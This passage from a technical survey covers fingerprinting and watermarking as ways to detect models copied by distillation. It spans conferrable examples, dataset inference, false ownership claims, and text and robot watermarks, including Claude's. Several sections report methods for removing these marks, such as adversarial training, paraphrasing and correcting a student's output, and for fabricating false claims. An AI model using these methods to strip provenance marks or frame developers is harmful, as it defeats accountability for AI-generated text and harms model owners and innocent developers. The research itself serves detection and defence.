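Lukas and colleagues (Lukas and Kerschbaum also worked on the comparison of eleven watermarking schemes) therefore search directly for inputs that separate the two groups. They look for adversarial examples that fool the teacher and its students into the same wrong answer but do not fool independent models, and call them conferrable. The score for an image x and a wrong class t is

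Confer(x, t) = S(x, t) × (1 − R(x, t))

where S is the share of students that put x in class t and R is the share of independent models that do. If 90% of students and 20% of independent models give the wrong answer, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An image that fools everyone scores 0, as does one that fools nobody.

The owner can measure these shares only by training both kinds of model:

1. The owner trains 18 students on the teacher's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels.
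2. Starting from a photograph, the owner adjusts the pixels by at most ε to raise the score, using the average probabilities of each group in place of the shares. Two more terms in the loss push the teacher away from its original answer and keep the students close to the teacher.
3. The owner keeps the image only if it scores at least 0.95 on these 36 models.

The images work less well on models that were not used in the search. At ε = 0.01, they fooled 85% of new students and 42% of new independent models, for a score of 0.49. At ε = 0.15, they fooled 98% of the students and 75% of the independent models, and the score fell to 0.24. Larger changes make the images more likely to fool both kinds of model. Even so, at ε = 0.025 well-trained students scored about 30 percentage points above independent models, and every student outscored every independent model. The fingerprint also survived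 in students with other architectures and in those trained only on hard labels.

The teacher's mistakes probably carry much of this fingerprint, since they are where its labels differ from the true ones. Two of the experiments fit this explanation. Retention fell as Lukas and colleagues replaced more of the teacher's labels with true ones. It rose when the copier switched from the teacher's training images to photographs from a different collection, CINIC, on which the teacher presumably makes more mistakes.

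A copier can still remove the fingerprint without losing accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, cut retention to 15%. The student was right on 89.75% of the test images, slightly more than the teacher's 89.30%. Starting from a pretrained network also worked, provided that the copier had CIFAR-10 images. Lukas and colleagues suggest that such a student needs too few updates to pick up the teacher's weaknesses. They propose using adversarially trained models in the search for fingerprint images, but did not test this.

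### Dataset inference

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses the owner's private training data as the fingerprint. Training pushes a network's decision boundaries away from its training examples. A student trained to imitate the network should therefore also have boundaries unusually far from the owner's training images, even if it was never trained on them.

The test needs only hard labels from the suspect:

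1. The owner takes an image and adds noise in a random direction, step by step, until the suspect's answer changes. The distance covered estimates how far the image is from the boundary. Thirty such walks give thirty distances.
2. A small network, which the owner has trained on distances from the original model, turns the thirty numbers into one score. Lower scores mean that the image looks like training data.
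3. The owner does this for m private images and m public ones, and compares the mean scores:

Δμ = mean(public) − mean(private)

t = Δμ / √((s²ₚᵤᵦ + s²ₚᵣᵢᵥ)/m)

The two s² terms are the variances of the scores. If t is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the owner declares the suspect a copy. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

A linear classifier shows why the test averages over several images. Suppose that each input includes D numbers of pure noise with variance σ². Training adds every example to the weights, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. When the classifier sees a training example again, the example's noise is multiplied by the copy of that noise in the weights, which raises its margin by Dσ² on average. The noise of the other n examples also affects the margin, with a standard deviation of about σ²√(nD). With 50,000 examples and D = 900, the average increase is 900σ²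 and the standard deviation is about 6,700σ². Someone guessing from one image whether it was in the training set would be right only 52.6% of the time, but the increase can be detected by averaging over enough images.

Real networks memorise more, so detection takes far fewer images. With ten private images, Maini and colleagues detected CIFAR-10 students with a p-value (the chance of so large a difference arising by luck) of about 1 in 10,000. On CIFAR-100, the p-value for students was about 1 in 10, which is too weak to support an accusation. A CIFAR-100 student trained on soft labels needed 40 images to reach a p-value of 1 in 100, and fewer than 50 were enough for most of the attacks they tested. Testing 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries.

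On CIFAR-10, Δμ was 1.05 for students trained on soft labels and 1.01 for those trained on hard labels, so the exact probabilities seem to add little. The fingerprint probably comes from where the teacher's decision boundaries fall among the copier's photographs. If a student's boundaries are in about the same places, the owner's images will be about as far from them as from the teacher's. But a model trained independently to solve the same task well may have similar boundaries too.

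Szyller, Zhang and colleagues showed in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) that this can lead to false accusations. They split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, gave one half to the owner and the other to an honest developer, and ran the published test with ten images. Δμ was 1.62 for the owner's model and 1.14 for the honest one, whose p-value was about 1 in 100 million. Revealing more images increased the statistical confidence in the false accusation. The honest model's Δμ was also higher than that of the real students in the original experiments, which suggests that a stricter threshold would not solve the problem, although the set-ups differed.

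The original control didn't reveal this because its innocent model had been trained on the same public images that the test used for comparison. This training made the model unusually confident on those images, which made it look more innocent.

The reason the new honest model failed is less clear. Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on the same kind of data have similar margins. But this model was trained on neither the owner's images nor the public ones, so its margins should have been about the same on both. The two sets of photographs may differ slightly in a way that affects any model. Testing the model on two random halves of a single collection it wasn't trained on would show whether they do.

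Szyller and colleagues could not repair the test by giving the scoring network more data or more layers. The honest model's p-value stayed at 1 in 10 million or below. A thief could also evade the test through adversarial training. When Szyller and colleagues trained a network this way on the owner's stolen dataset, which should be the easiest theft to detect, Δμ fell from 1.59 to 0.12. The thief's accuracy dropped from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Adding more noise during the test did not help the owner.

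Researchers are still working out which comparison data to use. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) proposes a related test that doesn't need unseen images or extra models trained for comparison.

### Choosing a threshold

With random trigger labels, the owner can calculate the chance of a false accusation in advance. Some recent watermark tests also allow this. Karim and colleagues rely on the randomness of the secret bits, and *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) ranks the owner's key against decoy keys. A fingerprint has no random key, so owners have to train some models that weren't copied from theirs and use them to estimate how often such models match.

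The conferrable examples provide figures for a worked example. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with small pictures, Lukas and colleagues report matches of 34%, 47%, 47%, 50% and 61% for five independent models. Eight students with fresh weights matched between 76% and 99%. Any threshold between 61% and 76% would have sorted these 13 models perfectly, but the next model may fall outside both ranges. The independent models have a mean of 47.8% and a standard deviation of 9.6 points, and the students have a mean of 93.1% and a standard deviation of 7.8. If both groups follow normal distributions, and the owner tests 1,000 suspects of which ten are students, the expected results are:

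| Threshold | Chance of accusing an independent model | Chance of missing a student | Innocent models accused, out of 990 | Students caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.001% | 102 | 10 |
| 70% | 1.1% | 0.15% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.04% | 4.6% | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 0.0006% | 34% | 0.006 | 6.6 |

At a threshold of 70%, half of the accusations are false despite seemingly low error rates, because honest models far outnumber student models. At 80%, the owner misses one student model in 20 and accuses an innocent developer in fewer than half of searches.

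These probabilities are too optimistic because they rest on only five independent models. Allowing for uncertainty in the mean and spread of those models' scores raises the chance of a false accusation at 80% from about 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 50. The owner would need many more independent models, preferably from other developers, to justify the smaller figure. The choice of models also matters, because the one with the highest score, 61%, was also the most accurate of the five. A sample of less accurate models could therefore make the test look safer than it is.

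### Dishonest claimants

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a dishonest claimant who wants to win a case against someone who copied nothing. The claimant has to seal the evidence before the victim's model appears, and so prepares inputs that will fool models built later.

A claimant can make a fingerprint that matches independently trained models, because adversarial examples often transfer between models trained for the same task. The claimant trains a model and several independent ones, alters photographs until all of the models give wrong answers, and seals the altered photographs as a fingerprint. The search for conferrable examples does the opposite, rejecting any image that fools independent models. An honest model that someone else later trains for the task is likely to match the claimant's fingerprint.

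Liu and colleagues tested the attack against three ways of setting the threshold: the highest score among independent models, the lowest score among copies, and the average over both groups. The table gives the results for the conferrable fingerprint. The innocent suspects differed from the claimant's model in architecture and training data.

| Task | Highest independent score | Average of both groups | Lowest copy score | Innocent suspect's score under attack |
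|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
| Faces | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

The suspect in the last row was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. The claimant knew neither its architecture nor its training data. The strictest threshold failed in all three cases, even though it would miss any student that scored slightly below the lowest-scoring sampled copy.

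The same attack works against dataset inference if the claimant shifts the supposedly private images away from the boundary, so that any competent model will classify them with high confidence. Liu and colleagues expect it to work against IPGuard too. It also beat abstract-picture triggers, the entangled watermark and DAWN. On CIFAR-10, the attack took about 14 minutes, plus three hours to train ten independent models. Even a claimant's model with 75% accuracy was enough to beat the average threshold against a suspect model with 86.3%. The claimant needs data similar to the suspect's, which may protect models trained on rare or private data.

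### Remedies against false claims

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the claimant's inputs on them, which they consider more effective than a cryptographic proof. If the test would identify those models as stolen too, the judge rejects the claim. A claimant could use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave and craft inputs that don't trigger the test on them, so the judge would have to limit disputes or charge for them.

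The owner could also register only the model, and the judge would generate the fingerprint images if a dispute arose. This saves work because most owners never bring a case. Having the judge generate the fingerprint does not help with dataset inference, since a claimant can tamper with the training data beforehand. A cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the procedure would also have to cover the model's training, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

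Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) change what the test compares in *FIT-Print*. They found that newer fingerprints, which measure how similar two models' outputs are, also fail against a dishonest claimant. The claimant creates images so easy to classify that every good model gives nearly the same confident answer. In one test on dog breeds, this reduced the distance between the claimant's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, which is less than the average distance of 0.108 for real copies.

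Shao and colleagues fix a target in advance, a string of +1s and −1s. The owner alters the test images until the distances between the model's outputs, or a measure of which parts of each image affect its output, encode the string. The verifier then compares the suspect model's results with the string instead of with the results of the owner's model. Easy images no longer help a claimant, because two models can agree on them without producing the string. Shao and colleagues report that the method identified every reused model, flagged no independent one and defeated every false claim they tried. A claimant could still look for images that produce the string on many independent models at once, so the judge's check on such models remains useful.

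Honest developers can protect themselves against false claims with adversarial training, but it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 suspect this way, its score under attack fell from 94.3% to 32.5% and its accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Adversarial training also removed conferrable examples from students and hid a stolen dataset from dataset inference, so a judge could not tell from its use whether a developer feared a false claim or a true one.

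## When the labels are text

A classifier answers each query with a single label, but a language model writes a passage one token at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A copier who trains a student on the text gets a hard label for every token, so one query can return hundreds of labels.

The owner also has much more freedom in choosing these labels. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Changing a classifier's hard label usually makes the answer worse, but here either word works. A choice between two equally likely words can hold one bit. If one token in ten is such a choice, 20,000 answers of 300 tokens each can hold 600,000 bits. The mistakes in 20,000 labels from an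 accurate ten-class classifier could hold only about 10,600 bits.

A text watermark marks ordinary answers through their choice of words, so someone copying the model collects the watermark along with the text, even without sending a secret trigger.

### A keyed preference for some tokens

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, describe a common scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues devised. For every new token, the owner's software does the following:

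1. It combines the secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, in a hash function.
2. It uses the result to pick a share γ of the vocabulary at random. These tokens form the green list.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "grey" is green. With δ = 3, the odds of "grey" rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and its probability goes from 50% to 95%. When only one token is right, the mark has little effect. A token with a probability of 99.9% falls only to 98% if every other token is green. The green list changes with the window, so "grey" may be green after "cold and" but not after "dull and".

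To test a text, the owner recomputes the list at each position and counts the green tokens. If G of T tokens are green, the count lies

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

standard deviations above what chance would give. Take γ = 0.5 and a text of 10,000 tokens, 52% of them green. Then G is 5,200, the expected count is 5,000, the standard deviation is √2,500 = 50, and z = 4. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 32,000 tests. Weaker preferences take much more text to detect:

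| Tokens | Green share | z | Chance for an unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 1.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 50.2% | 0.4 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.2% | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |

These odds assume that each token of an unmarked text independently has the same chance γ of being green. But texts repeat themselves, and a given token after a given window is either always green or never green. If the 10,000 tokens consist of 2,500 combinations of window and token that each occur four times, the standard deviation is 100 instead of 50. The z of 4 is then really 2, which an unmarked text reaches by chance once in 44 tests. The owner can avoid this error by scoring each combination only once.

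The owner's prompts can cause a worse error. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used marked prompts to test a model that had never seen marked training data. Although they scored each combination only once, the average p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰, which is overwhelming but false evidence that the model had trained on marked data. A model that repeats phrases from a marked prompt also repeats the prompt's green tokens. When they also excluded windows that appeared in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give for such a model.

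### Why a student picks up the preference

Training makes the student more likely to write whatever the teacher wrote. If "cold and" occurs many times in the teacher's text and "grey" nearly always follows, the student learns to write "grey" there without needing the key. But the green lists for different windows are unrelated, so the student has to learn each window's preference separately, and it can only do so for windows that recur in its training text.

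Sander and colleagues call this inheritance radioactivity. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, watermarked with δ = 3 and a window of two tokens. They then trained Llama-1, an earlier model of the same size, on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The two models had been trained on different data, so the effect did not need the shared starting weights that help subliminal learning. The student trained only on marked text averaged 15.7% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 15.8% for one trained on unmarked text.

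How much marked text the student must have seen depends on what the owner can examine:

| What the owner can examine | Does the owner have the texts the copier used? | Marked share of the training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect's token scores | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Its answers only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The suspect's token scores | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Its answers only | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

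If the owner can see the suspect model's scores, they can feed it marked text and check what it would output at each position. With only the model's answers, the owner has to keep generating text until suitable windows appear. Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens for the answers-only test and could score 600,000 of them.

A positive result shows that the student learned from marked text, but not that its developer queried the teacher. The developer may have got the text from a public dataset, or from paid annotators who used a chatbot. Marked text is less likely to make up 5% or 10% of the training data by accident than 1%, so the weaker tests, which detect only larger shares, are less likely to implicate an honest developer this way. Gu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the IBM patent) add that someone could deliberately train a student to write text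 with another company's mark, and use it to damage that company's reputation.

### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

A large δ makes the model write tokens it would otherwise have avoided, which can make the text worse. Other schemes change only the source of the random draw. In one that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key and the window give each token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The model then writes the token with the largest value of

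rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the token's ordinary probability. If "overcast" and "grey" both have a probability of 0.5 and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the values are 0.81 and 0.36, and the model writes "overcast". Another window gives other numbers, and over many windows each word wins half the time. But after this particular window "overcast" wins whenever the probabilities are the same, which gives a student something to learn.

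Gu and colleagues tested how easily students learn a watermark from marked text. They trained copies of Llama 2 on 640,000 marked samples of 256 tokens each. At the settings that distorted the text most, the students learned the watermark well enough for detection tests to give median p-values below 0.0001 on texts of only 200 tokens. Watermarks with less distortion took more data to learn and were weaker in the students' output.

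In August 2026, Anthropic announced a mark for Claude's text. It is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that also changes only the random draw. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text. The company says the mark is invisible to readers and has no practical effect on quality. Anthropic is adding it to older models too, though it may be unreliable on some of them under non-default sampling settings.

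If a student inherited this mark, the mark would identify Claude as the source but not the account that collected the answers, because it contains no customer information. The mark is also sparser in code and factual passages, where Claude has fewer options for the next token, so a student trained mainly on code might show little of it.

### Can a student keep the skill and lose the mark?

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, had GLM-4-9b-chat write 200,000 questions with answers. They used these to train two students, Llama-7b and the smaller Llama-3.2-1b. First they measured how much of the mark Llama-7b inherited if nobody tried to remove it. The table gives median p-values for a million tokens of its output:

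| Preceding tokens in the window | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| One | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| Two | below 10⁻²² | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Longer windows of preceding tokens recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens the watermark favors after each one. With a window of three tokens, neither watermark remained in the student, even though the copier did nothing to remove them.

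The smallest of these numbers should not be taken literally, because they depend entirely on the independence assumption, which fails in Pan and colleagues' own control. For SynthID-Text with no preceding tokens, the p-value of an unmarked student rose from 0.967 to 0.999 as the text grew from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, when it should have stayed around 0.5. Some common tokens probably scored low under that key. Under another key they might score high, and the same test could then falsely detect a watermark in an unmarked model.

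Pan and colleagues next tried three ways of removing the mark. Two rewrote the teacher's text before training, either with an ordinary paraphrasing model or with one that steered away from the suspected mark. The third left the training alone and corrected the finished student's choice of tokens as it wrote. These are the results for Llama-7b and a green list with one preceding token:

| Removal method | p-value at 30,000 tokens | ARC (science questions) | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Preparation |
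|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 10⁻⁷⁸ | 44.0% | 43.8% | 3.99 | none |
| Ordinary rewriting | 10⁻⁷ | 42.8% | 41.0% | 3.40 | 31.8 hours |
| Targeted rewriting | 0.74 | 41.0% | 40.9% | 2.94 | 37.1 hours |
| Correcting the output | 0.012 | 43.7% | 43.5% | 4.02 | 3.6 hours |

Before distillation, the student scored 41.8%, 34.1% and 2.64 on the three benchmarks. Targeted rewriting removed the mark but also much of the student's gains from distillation. Correcting the output kept nearly all of those gains. The preparation times are averages over all settings on eight high-end graphics processors. Correction also adds about 7 milliseconds per token when the student generates text, or about 7 seconds per 1,000 tokens.

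Pan and colleagues' figures suggest that some of the mark remains after the output is corrected, although they conclude that the correction eliminates it thoroughly. The p-value was 0.099 at 10,000 tokens, 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000. These correspond to z-scores of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2, which grow as they would if a small constant preference were adding up. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a z-score of about 7, which chance would produce about once in a trillion tests. An owner can collect that much text from a public service. Targeted rewriting shows no such trend.

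Using several teachers also weakens the marks. When half the training text came from a teacher with a green list and half from one with SynthID-Text, the p-values rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ for the green list and from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Part of this rise is dilution, since each mark was in only half of the text. Pan and colleagues evaluated only one teacher model, GLM-4-9b-chat, and mostly English tasks, so the size of the effects may differ for other models and languages.

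### Detection from answers alone

Counting green tokens works only where the suspect happens to repeat windows it learned from the teacher. Chang and colleagues, in *Watermark Basins*, try to avoid this limitation by comparing texts as a whole. Their test needs only the suspect's answers and works as follows:

1. The owner takes a small unmarked model and calculates how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. This gives a long list of numbers, a gradient.
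2. The owner does the same for text that the teacher wrote under the claimed key, and for text it wrote under each of 999 decoy keys.
3. The owner removes from every gradient the 100 directions in which unmarked models differ most, since these mainly reflect the task and the style of writing.
4. The owner measures how closely the suspect's remaining gradient points in the same direction as the one for each key, and ranks the keys.

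If k decoys score at least as high as the claimed key, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000. For a model that never learned from the marked text, the claimed key is one random key among a thousand, so every rank is equally likely, even if the tokens are not independent.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students of 24 kinds on mathematical solutions from a marked teacher, and repeated this for three window lengths. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the new test detected 79% of students with the shortest window and 45% with the longest. The counting test of Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older test, which improves if it gives more weight to positions where the teacher had several likely next tokens. In one set of students marked with the shortest window, this weighting raised its detection rate from 28% to 60%, though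 the new test still did better.

Chang and colleagues argue that students mostly escape detection by failing to learn the task. That was often true, but the Qwen3-8B-Base students answered 87% of school mathematics problems correctly and were detected only 24% of the time with the longest window. The new test is not always better than the counting test. With the shortest window, it detected 7% of the Gemma-2-2B students, which were poor at mathematics, while the counting test detected 88%. An owner would do well to run both tests, with a stricter threshold because running two gives a second chance of a false alarm.

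The test's result also depends on how much marked text the student model was trained on and on the subject of that text. With the longest window and a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training texts were marked, but the detection rate exceeded 90% once three quarters were marked. Models trained on marked mathematical text showed almost no sign of the watermark when the owner questioned them about programming or general topics. A negative result on one subject therefore doesn't rule out that a model was trained on marked text.

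The effect of further training depended heavily on its kind. After reinforcement learning, in which the student is rewarded for good answers, the test still detected every student at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But this training barely changed the students, moving their weights roughly 10 to 100 times less than further training on example texts did. After training on unmarked programming and science solutions, the test detected only 3% of students marked with the shortest window, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, though the counting test still detected 39%. These students' mathematics scores had risen by 4.8 points, so losing the visible mark did not make them worse at mathematics.

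Chang and colleagues suggest that the mark survives in the weights even when it no longer appears in the answers, because a test with access to the student's token scores flagged 92% of the same students. However, that test used the texts the students had trained on. Chang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the result shows the students had memorized those texts, which is a weaker claim than that the mark survives.

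### A habit of conversation

Rewriting the teacher's text changes the tokens but may preserve its conversational habits. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses such habits as the watermark. The teacher follows hidden instructions to end its answers with a question about the user's purpose, or to include a remark such as "In practice, this works best when". The owner then checks how often a suspect model does the same.

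The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The 63 students came from three families of small models and had about a billion parameters each. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the habit, and its judgments agreed well with those of human judges.

| Model | Question after every answer | Question after a fifth of answers | Remark in a fifth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
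| Teacher | 90.9% | 17.8% | about 17% |
| Gemma student | 80.9% | 15.5% | 11.7% |
| OLMo student | 73.6% | 32.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen student | 41.1% | 16.0% | 7.4% |

Students of the unmarked teacher showed these habits in less than 2% of their answers. That comparison overstates how strong the evidence would be in a dispute, because the students started as raw text predictors with no training as assistants, and many commercial assistants already end answers with a question. As with a fingerprint, the owner has to measure how often unrelated assistants have the habit.

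The habit is also easy to see. In one study, 20 people rated conversations with the marked versions within 0.22 points of the unmarked one on a five-point scale, so users did not mind the habit. But a copier who reads thousands of answers is looking for patterns and could remove the questions before training. Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ingrain) rewrote only the prompts and left rewriting the answers for later work.

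### Two marks for a robot

An experiment with robots separates what a student can learn from what it cannot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, worked with two models that turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. For each short stretch of movement, the model draws a list of random numbers z from a normal distribution and transforms it into commands. The owner replaces some of these draws with

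z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr

where r is a list of numbers computed from the key, an identifier for the current run and the position in the run. Both z and r have a variance of 1, so z′ has a variance of (1 − β²) + β² = 1 and the same normal distribution as before. Without the key, each draw looks like ordinary noise.

A model's owner can test a suspect robot service by searching for the random numbers that best explain the robot's movements and comparing them with r. With 16 runs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the owner detected every marked service that still ran the owner's model, in all four combinations of model and robot.

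The mark vanished when Liu and colleagues trained students on the teacher's movements. The AUC, the probability that a marked student scores higher than an unmarked one, was 0.504 for one model and 0.508 for the other, and guessing gives 0.5. The teacher's movements contained the mark, since the owner could read it there. But r is new in every run, so the same situation gets a different push each time, and over many runs the pushes average out to zero. A student that learns what the teacher usually does in each situation therefore learns the same thing from a marked teacher as from an unmarked one.

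For comparison, they tried a mark that does repeat. They prepared 20, 80 or 160 fixed lists of numbers and used the robot's current state to choose which one to add to the noise, so the same state always got the same push. Students of this teacher inherited the mark, with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.87. If those scores come from single runs and the runs are independent, even at 0.74 an owner who added up the scores from 16 runs would catch about 90% of students at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The drawbacks were that the noise no longer had its normal distribution and that so few lists leave much less room for different keys.

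### Marks that students can learn and nobody can notice

A student learns a watermark by training on text that repeatedly makes the same word choices in the same contexts. Someone without the key can look for the same repetition. If the owner prevents it by using fresh random numbers for every run, the student can't learn the mark and someone without the key can't find it.

Text watermarks fall between the two robot marks, at a point that depends on the length of the window. Using a single green list for all windows gives the student the most examples to learn from, but anyone can find the list by counting words in enough text. When the list depends on the three preceding tokens, the pattern is much harder to find, and Pan and colleagues' students did not learn it. The targeted removal methods in their experiments worked because the marks that needed removing were the ones that repeated often.

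This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that readers cannot see its mark. A reader sees only a few pages and has no reason to compare how often "overcast" follows a particular phrase. Copiers who have collected millions of answers, as some reportedly have, could make that comparison, but they would have to suspect a mark and take the trouble to look. A student model learns the mark without anyone looking for it, so an owner may get some use from a mark that a determined analyst could find.

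Owners who store their answers can also use the individual texts that students memorise. An analyst can't find a pattern in a choice that occurs only once, but the student may repeat that choice when given the same text again. This is why Sander and colleagues could detect a marked share of only 1% when they had the texts the copier used. The owner doesn't need to know exactly which texts those were. In a test with access to the student's token scores and a marked share of 5%, they mixed the copier's texts with others from the same teacher. When the copier's texts made up 1% of the mixture, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶, little better than with none of them. At 5% it was 10⁻¹⁶. An owner could therefore test twenty times as much text as the copier had taken, including text from many wrongly suspected accounts.
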